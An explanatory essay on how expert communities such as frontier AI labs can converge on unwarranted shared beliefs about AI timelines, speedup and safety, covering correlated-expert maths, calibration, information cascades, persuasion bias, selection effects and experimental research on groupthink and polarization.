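# Belief drift in insular expert communities, and the checks against it in AI labs

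## When agreement among experts counts as evidence

An insular expert community is a group of specialists who draw most of their evidence, colleagues and professional approval from within the group. Such groups often know things that nobody else knows, but they are also prone to belief drift, a change in the group's shared view that new evidence about the world does not explain. Outsiders have trouble telling knowledge from drift, because in both cases they see well-informed people agreeing. This has become a practical problem with the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

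In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and a sample of American adults largely the same questions about the future of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

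The public may not follow AI closely, but outside specialists also expect less than the labs do. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys scientists, economists, industry figures and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on mostly political and economic questions. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that in spring 2026 the median expert still expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

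Should someone who has relied on the panel's date move towards the labs'? Some of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "AGI". Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted over the years, and the panel's definition is demanding. It requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A person could expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and AGI in that sense in 2045 without contradiction. Still, it would be surprising if definitions explained the whole gap.

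### Informative and self-reinforcing beliefs

A shared belief is informative when it rests on evidence that the outsider lacks. For example, a lab's staff may have used a model that nobody else has seen and changed their minds because of what it did. It can also be self-reinforcing, when selection, incentives or mutual imitation would sustain it whether or not it was true. If a lab hires only people who expect transformative AI by 2030, or if those who doubt it leave, the remaining staff will agree on 2030.

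Critics most often raise incentives. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that company heads have every reason to state the shortest possible timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability), and that nobody takes tobacco executives' word on the safety of tobacco. The objection is stronger against a chief executive seeking investors than against an engineer filling in an internal poll, though the engineer may own shares too. These incentives suggest only that any error would probably be toward timelines that are too short, not that the forecasts are wrong.

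A self-reinforcing belief can still be true. The lab that hired for 2030 may turn out to be right about 2030, but its consensus gave an outsider no reason to think so. An informative belief can also be wrong, because private evidence can mislead.

An expert's belief can rest partly on evidence and partly on an echo of the expert's own view. Imagine an engineer who watches an unreleased model finish a week's work overnight and moves a forecast two years earlier. Colleagues hear about it and move their forecasts earlier too. The engineer notices how many serious people now agree and moves the forecast another three years earlier. The engineer could not easily say how much of the resulting belief comes from what the model did and how much comes from agreement the engineer helped create.

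Suppose an outsider thinks some early date has a 20% chance of being right. If lab staff would believe in that date 90% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, then learning that they believe in it should raise the outsider's estimate to 69%. If they would believe in it 60% of the time even when it is wrong, the estimate should rise only to 27%. If they would believe in it 90% of the time either way, it should stay at 20%, however sincere, unanimous and convinced they are. The outsider therefore needs to know how likely lab staff would be to hold this view if it were wrong.

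### How many opinions a consensus contains

People tend to count heads, and heads mislead when errors are correlated, that is, when several people's mistakes tend to point the same way. Clemen and Winkler derived the correction in 1985, and Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated*, build on it. Take n experts who are equally accurate on average, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of the error in their average estimate is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance for a single expert. For m fully independent experts it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

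effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 experts and r = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 100 experts count as about 3.3 independent experts. The values of r in the table are illustrations, and the last row uses the number of staff who answered Anthropic's survey.

| Experts asked | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
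| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,334 | 1,334 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Going from 100 people to 1,334 adds almost nothing once r is above zero, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. Each person's error can be thought of as a private part plus a part shared by the whole group, and averaging cancels only the private parts. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes the information added by one more correlated expert as "usually very little". The formula also assumes that the group has no constant bias. If everyone's forecast is five years too early for the same reason, the group's average is less accurate than the table suggests.

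In Broomell and Budescu's model of why judges' estimates correlate, each judge forms an estimate as a weighted sum of cues, such as test results or sales figures, plus some random error. Judges agree more when the cues overlap with one another, when there are more of them, when the judges weight them alike, and when each judge's random error is small. In the simplest case, where two judges see the same cues and weight every cue equally, the correlation between their estimates is 1/(1 + d), where d is the ratio of random error to signal. If d is a quarter, the correlation is 0.8. The formula doesn't include how well the cues track the truth. Colleagues who watch the same demonstrations and learned from the same teachers how to interpret them will agree closely, even if the demonstrations are misleading.

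Real judges agree a good deal. In one experiment that Broomell and Budescu describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Studies of sports forecasters and economic modellers found correlations above 0.8. But these are correlations between judgments, and two excellent forecasters will give similar answers because both are close to the truth. The r in the formula should be the correlation between errors, which nobody can compute until the true values are known.

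Deference makes the problem worse because it is often invisible. If a hundred people each repeat a forecast from one of three colleagues they admire, the group has at most three independent opinions. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* treats AI timelines as a particularly worrying case and recommends that people say whose view they are repeating.

The labs' opinions still deserve attention, for two reasons. Three good independent opinions are worth having, and outsiders have correlated errors of their own. Academic economists and superforecasters read much of the same published material and rely on many of the same historical base rates, so the median of a panel of them deserves the same discount. Adding a different kind of expert would help more. Broomell and Budescu cite a 1978 result of Hogarth's that adding people who lower the group's average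 correlation improves accuracy more than adding those with the best individual records.

### Calibration and the Brier score

If agreement is a poor guide, the alternative is to check forecasts against events. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed expert panels that had estimated quantities whose true values later became known. It found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

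Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. For quantities, Cooke uses an equivalent check: whether experts' 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25.

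Suppose six of ten AI milestones happen. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 90% chance gets a Brier score of (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. One who gave every milestone 60% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, barely better than 0.25. A third forecaster gave 80% to five milestones, of which four happened, and 40% to the other five, of which two happened. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores 0.20, because the forecasts separated the likelier milestones from the less likely ones. Private knowledge should help experts make that separation.

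Ten questions about AI may all depend on one underlying fact, such as whether progress this year was fast. They then count as closer to two or three independent tests than ten, because the arithmetic for correlated experts also applies to correlated questions.

### Four tests

The most direct test of whether lab beliefs are informative is to compare the accuracy of insiders and outsiders on the same questions. If the beliefs are informative, insiders should do better, especially where their private knowledge bears on the answer. If the beliefs are mainly self-reinforcing, insiders should do no better, or should err repeatedly in the direction their incentives favour. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and judged that superforecasters had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, AI experts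 had somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. That favours the insiders, but someone who always predicts fast progress will also score well in a period when everything speeds up. Insiders' predictions that something would be slow or would fail are therefore more revealing.

Another test is whether outsiders move towards insiders once private information becomes public. The result has to be judged against how much private information there is. Buck, writing for the AI safety group Redwood Research in *How useful is the information you get*, guesses that working inside a lab is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Some secrets have been larger. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, quiet for ten months. Both are now public. If secrets alone explained why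 labs forecast earlier dates, a well-connected outsider today should believe roughly what insiders believed a few months ago, and a gap of fifteen or twenty years between their forecasts could not last. Buck's figure is a guess about information useful for safety work, from someone who talks to lab staff constantly. It may be too low for other people, but even tripling it would not explain a gap of decades.

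The survey supports the same conclusion. In *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean-language account of the survey, Park (2026) notes that staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can do today but different answers about what it will do later. The comparison is rough, because the staff sample covered every department and, unlike the public, had no "don't know" option. But it suggests that the two groups disagree more about AI's future than about its present. Using the tools every day may give staff a justified sense of the trend that press releases could not convey. Daily contact with colleagues who share that sense could also produce it, but would not justify it.

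Outsiders' views have been moving toward those of insiders. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute twice asked the same panellists how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a "short" timeline before ChatGPT meant ten or twenty years, which is about what a long one means now. By November 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) was reporting on experts who thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. This shift is consistent with the insiders having known something, but also with their mood having spread. Timing helps to distinguish the two explanations, because outsiders who are learning should change their views after a particular result appears, even if they never talk to lab staff.

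An independent measurement can settle some claims about the present right away. If staff say that AI has doubled their output, someone else can time the work. Their estimates should be close to the measured value, with some too high and some too low, if their beliefs are informative.

The last test is whether insiders will write down, in advance, what would change their minds. People whose view rests on evidence can usually name a result that would count against it and a date by which they would expect to see it. If the view is sustained by the group instead, it tends to survive every result because someone always has an explanation ready. This is the weakest of the four tests, since a lab can publish conditions so unlikely that they will never be met, and plenty of honest people with good evidence never write any down.

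### Three kinds of lab belief

"What the labs believe" covers at least three separate matters, and a lab could be right about one while drifting on another.

One belief that could drift in AI labs is how fast AI capabilities will grow. It would probably drift towards early dates, which attract money and recruits. It is also the easiest belief to check, because labs release models and outsiders test them.

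Another belief concerns speedup, meaning how much faster people or a lab already work because of AI. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, 59% of Anthropic staff said that a task suited to AI takes them a quarter of the time or less with its help, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. These impressions can be compared with company records. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. But more code per person doesn't necessarily mean faster research, and the records belong to the lab. Commenters on Redwood Research's blog have pressed Anthropic to clarify its estimate of how much AI accelerates its research. An error about speedup would also distort forecasts, because anyone who thinks AI is already doubling the pace of research will expect the next milestones sooner.

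Beliefs about how safe the lab's models and plans are could also drift, either towards comfort, since people like to think well of their own work, or towards alarm, in a team that hired people for being worried. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five aims, the first being that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an essay by an outside critic who credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture, has a section headed with the flat statement that they are not.

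Events will not settle that dispute quickly. A model that has caused no disaster may be safe, or it may not yet have been in a situation where it would cause one. Buck thinks insiders' most important private knowledge is about safety: how labs train models to behave, which problems turn up and what the staff do about them. Some lab employees told Buck that this knowledge had moderately changed their view of the risk, and others said it had made little difference. So outsiders have the most reason to want insiders' opinions on safety, where those opinions are hardest to check. Even an excellent record of predicting capabilities does not show that a lab's opinions on safety are reliable.

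## Models of how a group converges on a false belief

Economists and philosophers have studied how groups arrive at wrong views, using small mathematical models in which they can trace every step. Knowing how this happens helps in judging how likely a group would be to hold its view if the view were wrong. Four mechanisms are relevant to expert communities. None of them requires foolish or dishonest people, and one works without anybody changing their mind.

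### Information cascades

An information cascade occurs when people, one after another, follow earlier choices and set aside their own evidence. Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) arrived at the idea independently, in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* respectively.

Suppose the engineers at a company decide one at a time whether to back approach A or approach B. One approach is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Every engineer runs a private test that points to the better approach two times in three. Engineers can see what earlier colleagues chose but not their test results. When the evidence for A and B is equal, an engineer goes with their own test.

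The first engineer follows their own test, so everyone can infer its result. The second does the same, because a test that conflicts with the first choice only produces a tie. After two choices, everyone knows two test results. If both favoured A, the odds are 4 to 1 that A is better, since each result doubles them. A third test favouring B would only cut the odds to 2 to 1, so the third engineer backs A whatever their test shows. The fourth engineer realises this and learns nothing from the third choice. The odds stay at 4 to 1, so the fourth engineer also backs A, as does everyone after that.

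If the first two engineers disagree, their results cancel and the third is in the position the first was in. The company locks in as soon as one of these successive pairs agrees. A pair is right together with probability 4/9, wrong together with probability 1/9 and split with probability 4/9. Splits only postpone the outcome, so the probability of locking in on the wrong approach is

(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5

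It happens fast. After ten engineers, the chance that no cascade has begun is below 2%.

If 100 engineers pooled their test results and went with the majority, they would pick the wrong approach less than one time in a thousand. In a cascade, the same 100 are wrong one time in five, about as often as a majority vote among five engineers who had not consulted each other. An outsider who gave A a 20% chance of being right, and who knew that the company decides by cascade, should raise that to 50% on learning that everyone there backs A, whether that is ten people or ten thousand.

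The rule for ties affects how often a group goes wrong. Banerjee also has people follow their own signal when they are indifferent, an assumption he chose because it minimizes herding. Bikhchandani and colleagues have them flip a coin. With the same two-in-three tests, their formula gives a wrong cascade 2/7 of the time, or 29%, which is hardly better than the 33% error rate of one engineer working alone. A slight public leaning toward one option can mislead a group even more. In Banerjee's example, 100 diners choose between two restaurants, and all of them know that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine have private signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, so the second diner goes by the 51% chance and also chooses A, as do all the rest.

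Most ways of breaking a cascade let people see more of the evidence behind each other's choices. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, compare a group that sees only past choices with one that also sees the signals behind them, and the second group eventually gets the answer right. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) note a result of Lee's that people generally converge on the correct choice when they choose from a continuous range instead of between two options. Colleagues who tell each other "60%, because of this result" are therefore safer from cascades than colleagues who only see who has joined which project.

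New public information can also overturn a cascade, because even a long cascade rests on the evidence of a few early people. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private signals are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86% if an average of one further signal becomes public over those thousand decisions, and to 98% with an average of ten. A late arrival with much better evidence can overturn a cascade too.

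If the best-informed person chooses first and the others know it, the second person defers, and the whole group ends up relying on one person's information. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the least informed should ideally decide first, though they admit it is hard to see how that order would arise by itself.

In a review in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reports that groups in laboratory experiments largely behave as the model predicts, although individuals depart from it in both helpful and harmful ways.

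### Repeated opinions counted as new evidence

Cascade models assume that people reason flawlessly about who knew what. Most people don't track this so carefully, especially when they talk to the same colleagues every day. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) modelled people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear, and called this failing persuasion bias.

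Suppose three colleagues each tell an engineer that a milestone will arrive next year, and all three heard it from the same source, which is right two times in three. The engineer should be 67% confident. If the engineer treats the three reports as independent, the odds come out to 8 to 1, or 89% confidence.

DeMarzo and colleagues show that under persuasion bias, repetition also makes a person's influence depend on how well connected they are, not only on how accurate they are. In a hypothetical team of five with equally good evidence, the lead talks to all four others, who talk only to the lead. The lead thinks a milestone is two years away, and the others think ten. Every week, each person replaces their forecast with the average of their own and those they hear. An equally weighted average of the five opening forecasts would be 8.4 years, but the team settles on 6.9, because the lead's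 opening opinion ends up with 5/13 of the weight instead of a fifth. The lead gets this extra weight because the others hear the lead's view every week and one another's only through the lead, even though nobody defers to the lead's rank.

If all five talked to each other equally, they would settle on 8.4, though they might still be too sure of it. But Zollman reports that when some people are more reliable than others, groups do best if the reliable ones have more connections. A well-connected lead who does know more than the others will improve the team's forecast. The more general remedy is to keep track of where opinions came from.

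In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, persuasion bias also makes opinions on many separate issues line up along a single spectrum over time. In a lab, staff members' forecasts of AI capabilities might then predict their views on safety and on how much AI speeds up their work. This pattern would be only weak evidence of persuasion bias, because the questions are connected. Someone who expects fast progress has a good reason to think there is less time to make AI safe.

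### Denial that spreads between colleagues

Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models people who would rather not know the truth, whereas the people in both earlier mechanisms want to know it. The title is Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group's tendency to seek agreement rather than examine alternatives. Everyone in the model sees the same news at the same time, so no one can infer anything from other people's choices and no cascade can form.

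The members of a group work on a joint project, and each decides whether to put in effort. A member's eventual payoff is

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × colleagues' average effort]

Here θ is the value of the project, and 1 − α is how much a member's outcome depends on what colleagues do. With probability q the news is good and θ is high (θH). Otherwise the news is bad and θ is low (θL). Before the payoff arrives, members enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure. After bad news they can therefore feel better by ignoring it or explaining it away, but they then work on something they should have dropped.

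Whether this denial is contagious depends on the sign of θL. If it is positive, colleagues who carry on are still doing some good. Bénabou's example is a bank's staff issuing ordinary mortgages in a mild recession. Their misplaced enthusiasm makes the bad news less bad for everybody else, and so easier to accept. If θL is negative, colleagues who carry on increase the eventual loss. A member who accepts the bad news must also accept that extra loss, which makes denial more tempting. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

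Shared realism and shared denial can then both be stable, in the same group with the same facts, if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The left side is the gap between the good prospect and the bad one, multiplied by the chance of bad news. Bénabou interprets it as the basic temptation to believe in the good prospect, which would exist even if colleagues had no effect on one another. The right side is the loss that colleagues in denial inflict on a member, and it has to outweigh that temptation.

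For a project worth 1 after good news and −1 after bad, with good news 80% likely, the left side is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The right side is 0.7 if 70% of a member's payoff depends on colleagues, so the condition holds, but only 0.3 if 30% does, so it fails. Even when the condition holds, both shared realism and shared denial are possible only if members care moderately about anticipating the payoff. In the 70% case, with an effort cost of 0.1, no discounting of the future and a negligible cost of self-deception, anticipation has to matter between about 31% and 40% as much as the payoff itself. Everyone faces the facts below that range, and no one does above it.

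In Bénabou's analysis, the groups most at risk have a project that usually turns out well but could fail disastrously, and members who cannot easily leave because their skills, pensions or reputations are tied to it. In hierarchies, denial tends to spread downwards because managers affect their subordinates' prospects more than subordinates affect theirs. AI researchers fit this description only partly. Many could quickly find work at another company, which weakens the mechanism within any one lab. But changing employers would not protect them if AI did worldwide damage, and Bénabou extends the model to problems of that kind, such as global warming.

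Bénabou's claims about individuals have decent support. He cites experiments by Eil and Rao and by Möbius and colleagues in which people learned how they ranked on intelligence and, in Eil and Rao's experiment, also on looks. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and came closer to the correct adjustment after good news. For his claims about groups, Bénabou could cite case studies and official investigations, but no formal study of a whole firm or market.

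Publishing the bad news can stop a cascade, but it doesn't help here if everyone has already seen it. In Bénabou's model, worse news can push a closely bound group further into denial, though in other groups it leads people to accept the truth. His analysis favours protecting dissenters before any bad news arrives, because afterwards everyone may prefer to silence whoever brought it. Giving members less of a stake in one another's mistakes would also make them less prone to denial.

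### Selection

Recruitment alone can also move a group toward unanimity, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20% of the people qualified to work at a lab believe that AI will transform the world by 2030, and that believers are five times as likely as the others to apply. Believers then make up (20 × 5) / (20 × 5 + 80), or 56%, of the applicants.

If a share b of the pool holds a belief and believers are k times as likely to apply, their share among applicants is kb / (kb + 1 − b). Later filters multiply the ratio of believers to non-believers again. If 56% of applicants are believers and interviewers are twice as likely to hire a believer, believers make up 71% of new staff. If believers are also twice as likely to stay, they make up 83% of those who remain. Each filter could look reasonable by itself, since an employer may well prefer people who care about its mission.

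The calculation holds only if beliefs about AI affect who applies, who gets hired or who stays. If the best engineers apply for the salary and the computers, whatever they expect from AI, the lab's staff will hold roughly the same beliefs as the pool they came from. Selection can also favour people who know more, if the believers are the ones who have studied the evidence most closely. That would be a reason to trust them, but an outsider could have found the same people before any lab hired them.

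The most useful check is to ask staff what they believed before they joined. If they already held their present views, selection explains the consensus. If they changed their minds after joining, selection doesn't explain it, and either evidence or their new colleagues could have persuaded them.

Selection can also trigger persuasion bias. *A Model of Persuasion*, an earlier paper by DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2000), describes people who treat those they listen to as a representative sample of everyone with useful information. A doubtful new employee who does this will see that most well-informed people at lunch expect transformation by 2030, and may conclude that most well-informed people elsewhere do too. Some doubters will then change their minds, and the next recruit will see an even larger majority.

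### When less communication helps

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives the best-known argument that experts should perhaps talk to each other less, because sharing results can lead them astray. In its example, four medical researchers are comparing a familiar treatment with a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each tests whichever treatment they favour. The new treatment is in fact better, but the two researchers who try it both get mildly discouraging results, which has a 16% chance of happening. After all four share their findings, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now favours the new treatment, so it is never tested again and the error is permanent. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other discouraging result, that researcher's estimate would have fallen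 only to about 56%, and the testing would have continued.

Zollman simulated larger versions of this problem, running each network of researchers 10,000 times. Researchers arranged in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results, found the better treatment more often than researchers who all saw everyone's results, but took much longer. Among all possible networks of up to six people, sparser ones were generally slower but more reliable, because a run of misleading results influenced only the researchers nearby while others kept experimenting.

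Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model over a wider range of conditions for their 2017 paper *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Adding researchers also reduced the advantage. With 100 researchers and the treatments again a tenth of a point apart, the fully connected group found the truth in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the connected group took an average of 20 rounds and the ring 1,977.

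Sparse communication helps only when a question is hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and rival theories that are difficult to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that even then there are better remedies than hiding good data, such as having some researchers keep testing the unpopular option or demanding more evidence before dropping any option. In a later review, Zollman likewise finds that diversity helps mainly on difficult problems and that maintaining it delays agreement.

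The effect also requires that evidence stop arriving once people give up on an option. This condition fits an abandoned line of safety research reasonably well, but it fits timelines poorly, because labs will keep releasing models and outsiders will keep testing them whatever anyone forecasts. The case for keeping lab researchers apart is therefore stronger when they are deciding what to work on than when they are predicting how fast AI will improve.

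### Possibility, conditions and frequency

The four mechanisms would leave different signs. In a cascade, the group's opinion should depend heavily on who spoke first, and one good piece of public evidence could reverse it. If repetition is the cause, the shared view should be close to the early opinions of the best-connected people. If denial is the cause, people should respond more strongly to good news than to bad, especially those with the most to lose. If selection is the cause, staff will have held the belief before they arrived. Real groups will often show several of these signs at once.

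The models show that able, well-informed people can settle on a false belief, and under what conditions. If a group doesn't meet a mechanism's conditions, that mechanism is a poor explanation of the group's consensus. The models don't show how often the conditions occur. The one-in-five chance of a wrong cascade assumes tests that are right two times in three and a particular rule for ties, and nobody has measured the equivalent numbers for an AI lab. Rosenstock and colleagues say that researchers do not have a good sense of which real communities match which model, and they put more trust in results that hold when the assumptions change. One such result, in the models they discuss, is that a research community needs some diversity of belief for a while. Zollman writes that many of the field's larger predictions remain untested.

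## Experiments on groups that talk before they judge

The best-known account of how capable people talk one another into a mistake is the theory of groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis published in 1972. He based it on case histories of American foreign-policy disasters. Much of the theory has done badly in tests, but the evidence for several simpler effects of discussion is stronger.

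### Janis's theory and how it fared

Janis compared decisions that had ended badly, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War, with two that had gone well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, lists the four causes that Janis first proposed: a cohesive group, little contact with outsiders, a leader who promotes a favoured option, and no methodical way of comparing options. In 1982, after studying Watergate, Janis added three more causes: members who think alike, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem.

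According to the theory, these conditions make members seek agreement, which produces eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, take the group's morality for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, assume everyone else agrees and pressure anyone who disagrees. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. The group then considers too few options, ignores the risks of the one it prefers and decides badly.

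Case histories alone could not show that these conditions cause failure, since the conditions might be just as common in groups that succeed. Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to check this in *Assessing political group dynamics* (1992). They coded how historians portrayed the groups in Janis's seven cases and three more he had suggested. They used a Q-sort, in which a rater sorts a fixed set of statements by how well each describes the case. They then compared the results with the profiles expected of a groupthink group and a careful group.

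All seven original cases matched Janis's classifications, and Neville Chamberlain's cabinet, which appeased Nazi Germany, also fitted groupthink. Janis had suspected groupthink in two American rescue missions, for the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* and for the hostages in Iran, but neither fitted. The Iran mission failed anyway, so a group can deliberate carefully and still fail. The agreement on the original seven is weaker support than it seems, because the historians knew how each decision had turned out and may have described the failures as worse run for that reason.

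The same analysis found that, of the proposed causes, faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, but cohesion and outside stress were not. Cohesion predicts little partly because it is so common. Esser describes a 1989 reanalysis by McCauley in which all eight groups were cohesive, but only six showed groupthink. Cohesion can also make people more willing to speak. In three of the experiments Esser reviews, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of looser ones. In 1994, Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They found signs of harm only in large groups and in groups held together by mutual liking rather than commitment to the task.

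Cohesion may harm a group's decisions when the group is also under threat. In a 1992 experiment reported in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues made some groups cohesive by having members discuss what they had in common and wear group labels. They threatened some groups by saying that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, as Janis would have predicted, but so did groups that were neither cohesive nor threatened, which his theory doesn't explain. In a further experiment, threatened groups did better when the researchers gave them an excuse for possible failure.

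Evidence on leaders is more consistent. In several experiments, groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer solutions. In Leana's 1985 experiment, such groups tended to accept the leader's solution even though their members privately agreed with it less, so an anonymous poll would have shown less consensus than the meeting did. But *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) points out that studies of leadership style found no harm to group performance.

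Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in the theory's first 25 years, none of which supported the whole chain from causes through symptoms to bad decisions. They thought it ironic that researchers had so readily accepted a theory about excessive agreement. But Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory. More than a decade later, Rose (2011) found in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* that researchers had still adequately tested only a few of its 24 variables.

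So an outsider who hears that a lab's staff are close friends with a shared mission learns little about whether their beliefs are sound. It would be more useful to know whether the boss gives an opinion first and whether anyone has to compare the alternatives.

### Group polarization

Group polarization occurs when a like-minded group shifts towards a more extreme form of its initial view after discussion. Moscovici and Zavalloni demonstrated it with political attitudes in 1969. They asked French secondary-school students for their private opinions of President de Gaulle and of Americans, had small groups discuss each item until they agreed, and then asked for private opinions again. The students were mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans at first, and both attitudes became stronger after the discussions.

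*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* describes a comparable pattern in juries, whose awards of punitive damages tend to be far higher than the amount the median juror favoured before deliberating.

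Polarization can be a reasonable response to new arguments. Suppose there are seven arguments for option A and four for option B, all equally strong. Three colleagues each know all four for B, the same four for A, and one more for A that the others haven't heard. Each knows five arguments for A and four for B before the discussion, and seven for A and four for B afterwards, so they are right to favour A more strongly. Stasser and Titus, two psychologists who studied how groups share information, used this example to illustrate an explanation of polarization by Burnstein and Vinokur.

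This can't fully justify what happened in Colorado, because discussion moved the two cities in opposite directions on the same questions. If the evidence on global warming favoured one side, discussion moved one of the cities away from the evidence. Whether a shift is justified depends on how fairly the arguments a group hears represent the arguments that exist. In a lab that hires people for their belief in fast progress, staff will mostly hear arguments for it.

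Giving groups better material may prevent polarization. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, calls polarization a "striking empirical regularity". But in a Yale Law Journal essay (2000), he notes that groups organised by the political scientist James Fishkin, who gives participants material on each issue, do not systematically polarize.

### Facts that only one person knows

If most of the arguments for the better option are each known to only one member of a group, everyone may arrive preferring the worse one. Sharing these arguments in discussion should then correct the error. Stasser and Titus (1985) tested this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*.

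Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, distributed so that the group together had all eight. The researchers also gave these members flattering descriptions of a rival, either B for the whole group or B for half the group and C for the other half.

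| What members read | Members preferring A before discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67% | 83% |
| Partial facts that favoured B | 25% | 24% |
| Partial facts that split support between B and C | 21% | 12% |

Of the 38 groups with scattered facts, only seven chose A, and all seven included at least two people who had favoured A from the start. Initial disagreement between supporters of B and C didn't help groups choose A. After the discussion, members remembered more of the winner's good points than before, though most members had already known those points.

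Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already think.

This result has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when everyone had them all. Larger groups talked for longer and covered more of the shared facts, but not necessarily more of the facts that only one member held. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which most groups still chose the inferior option, even though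 participants were paid and all had the same goals.

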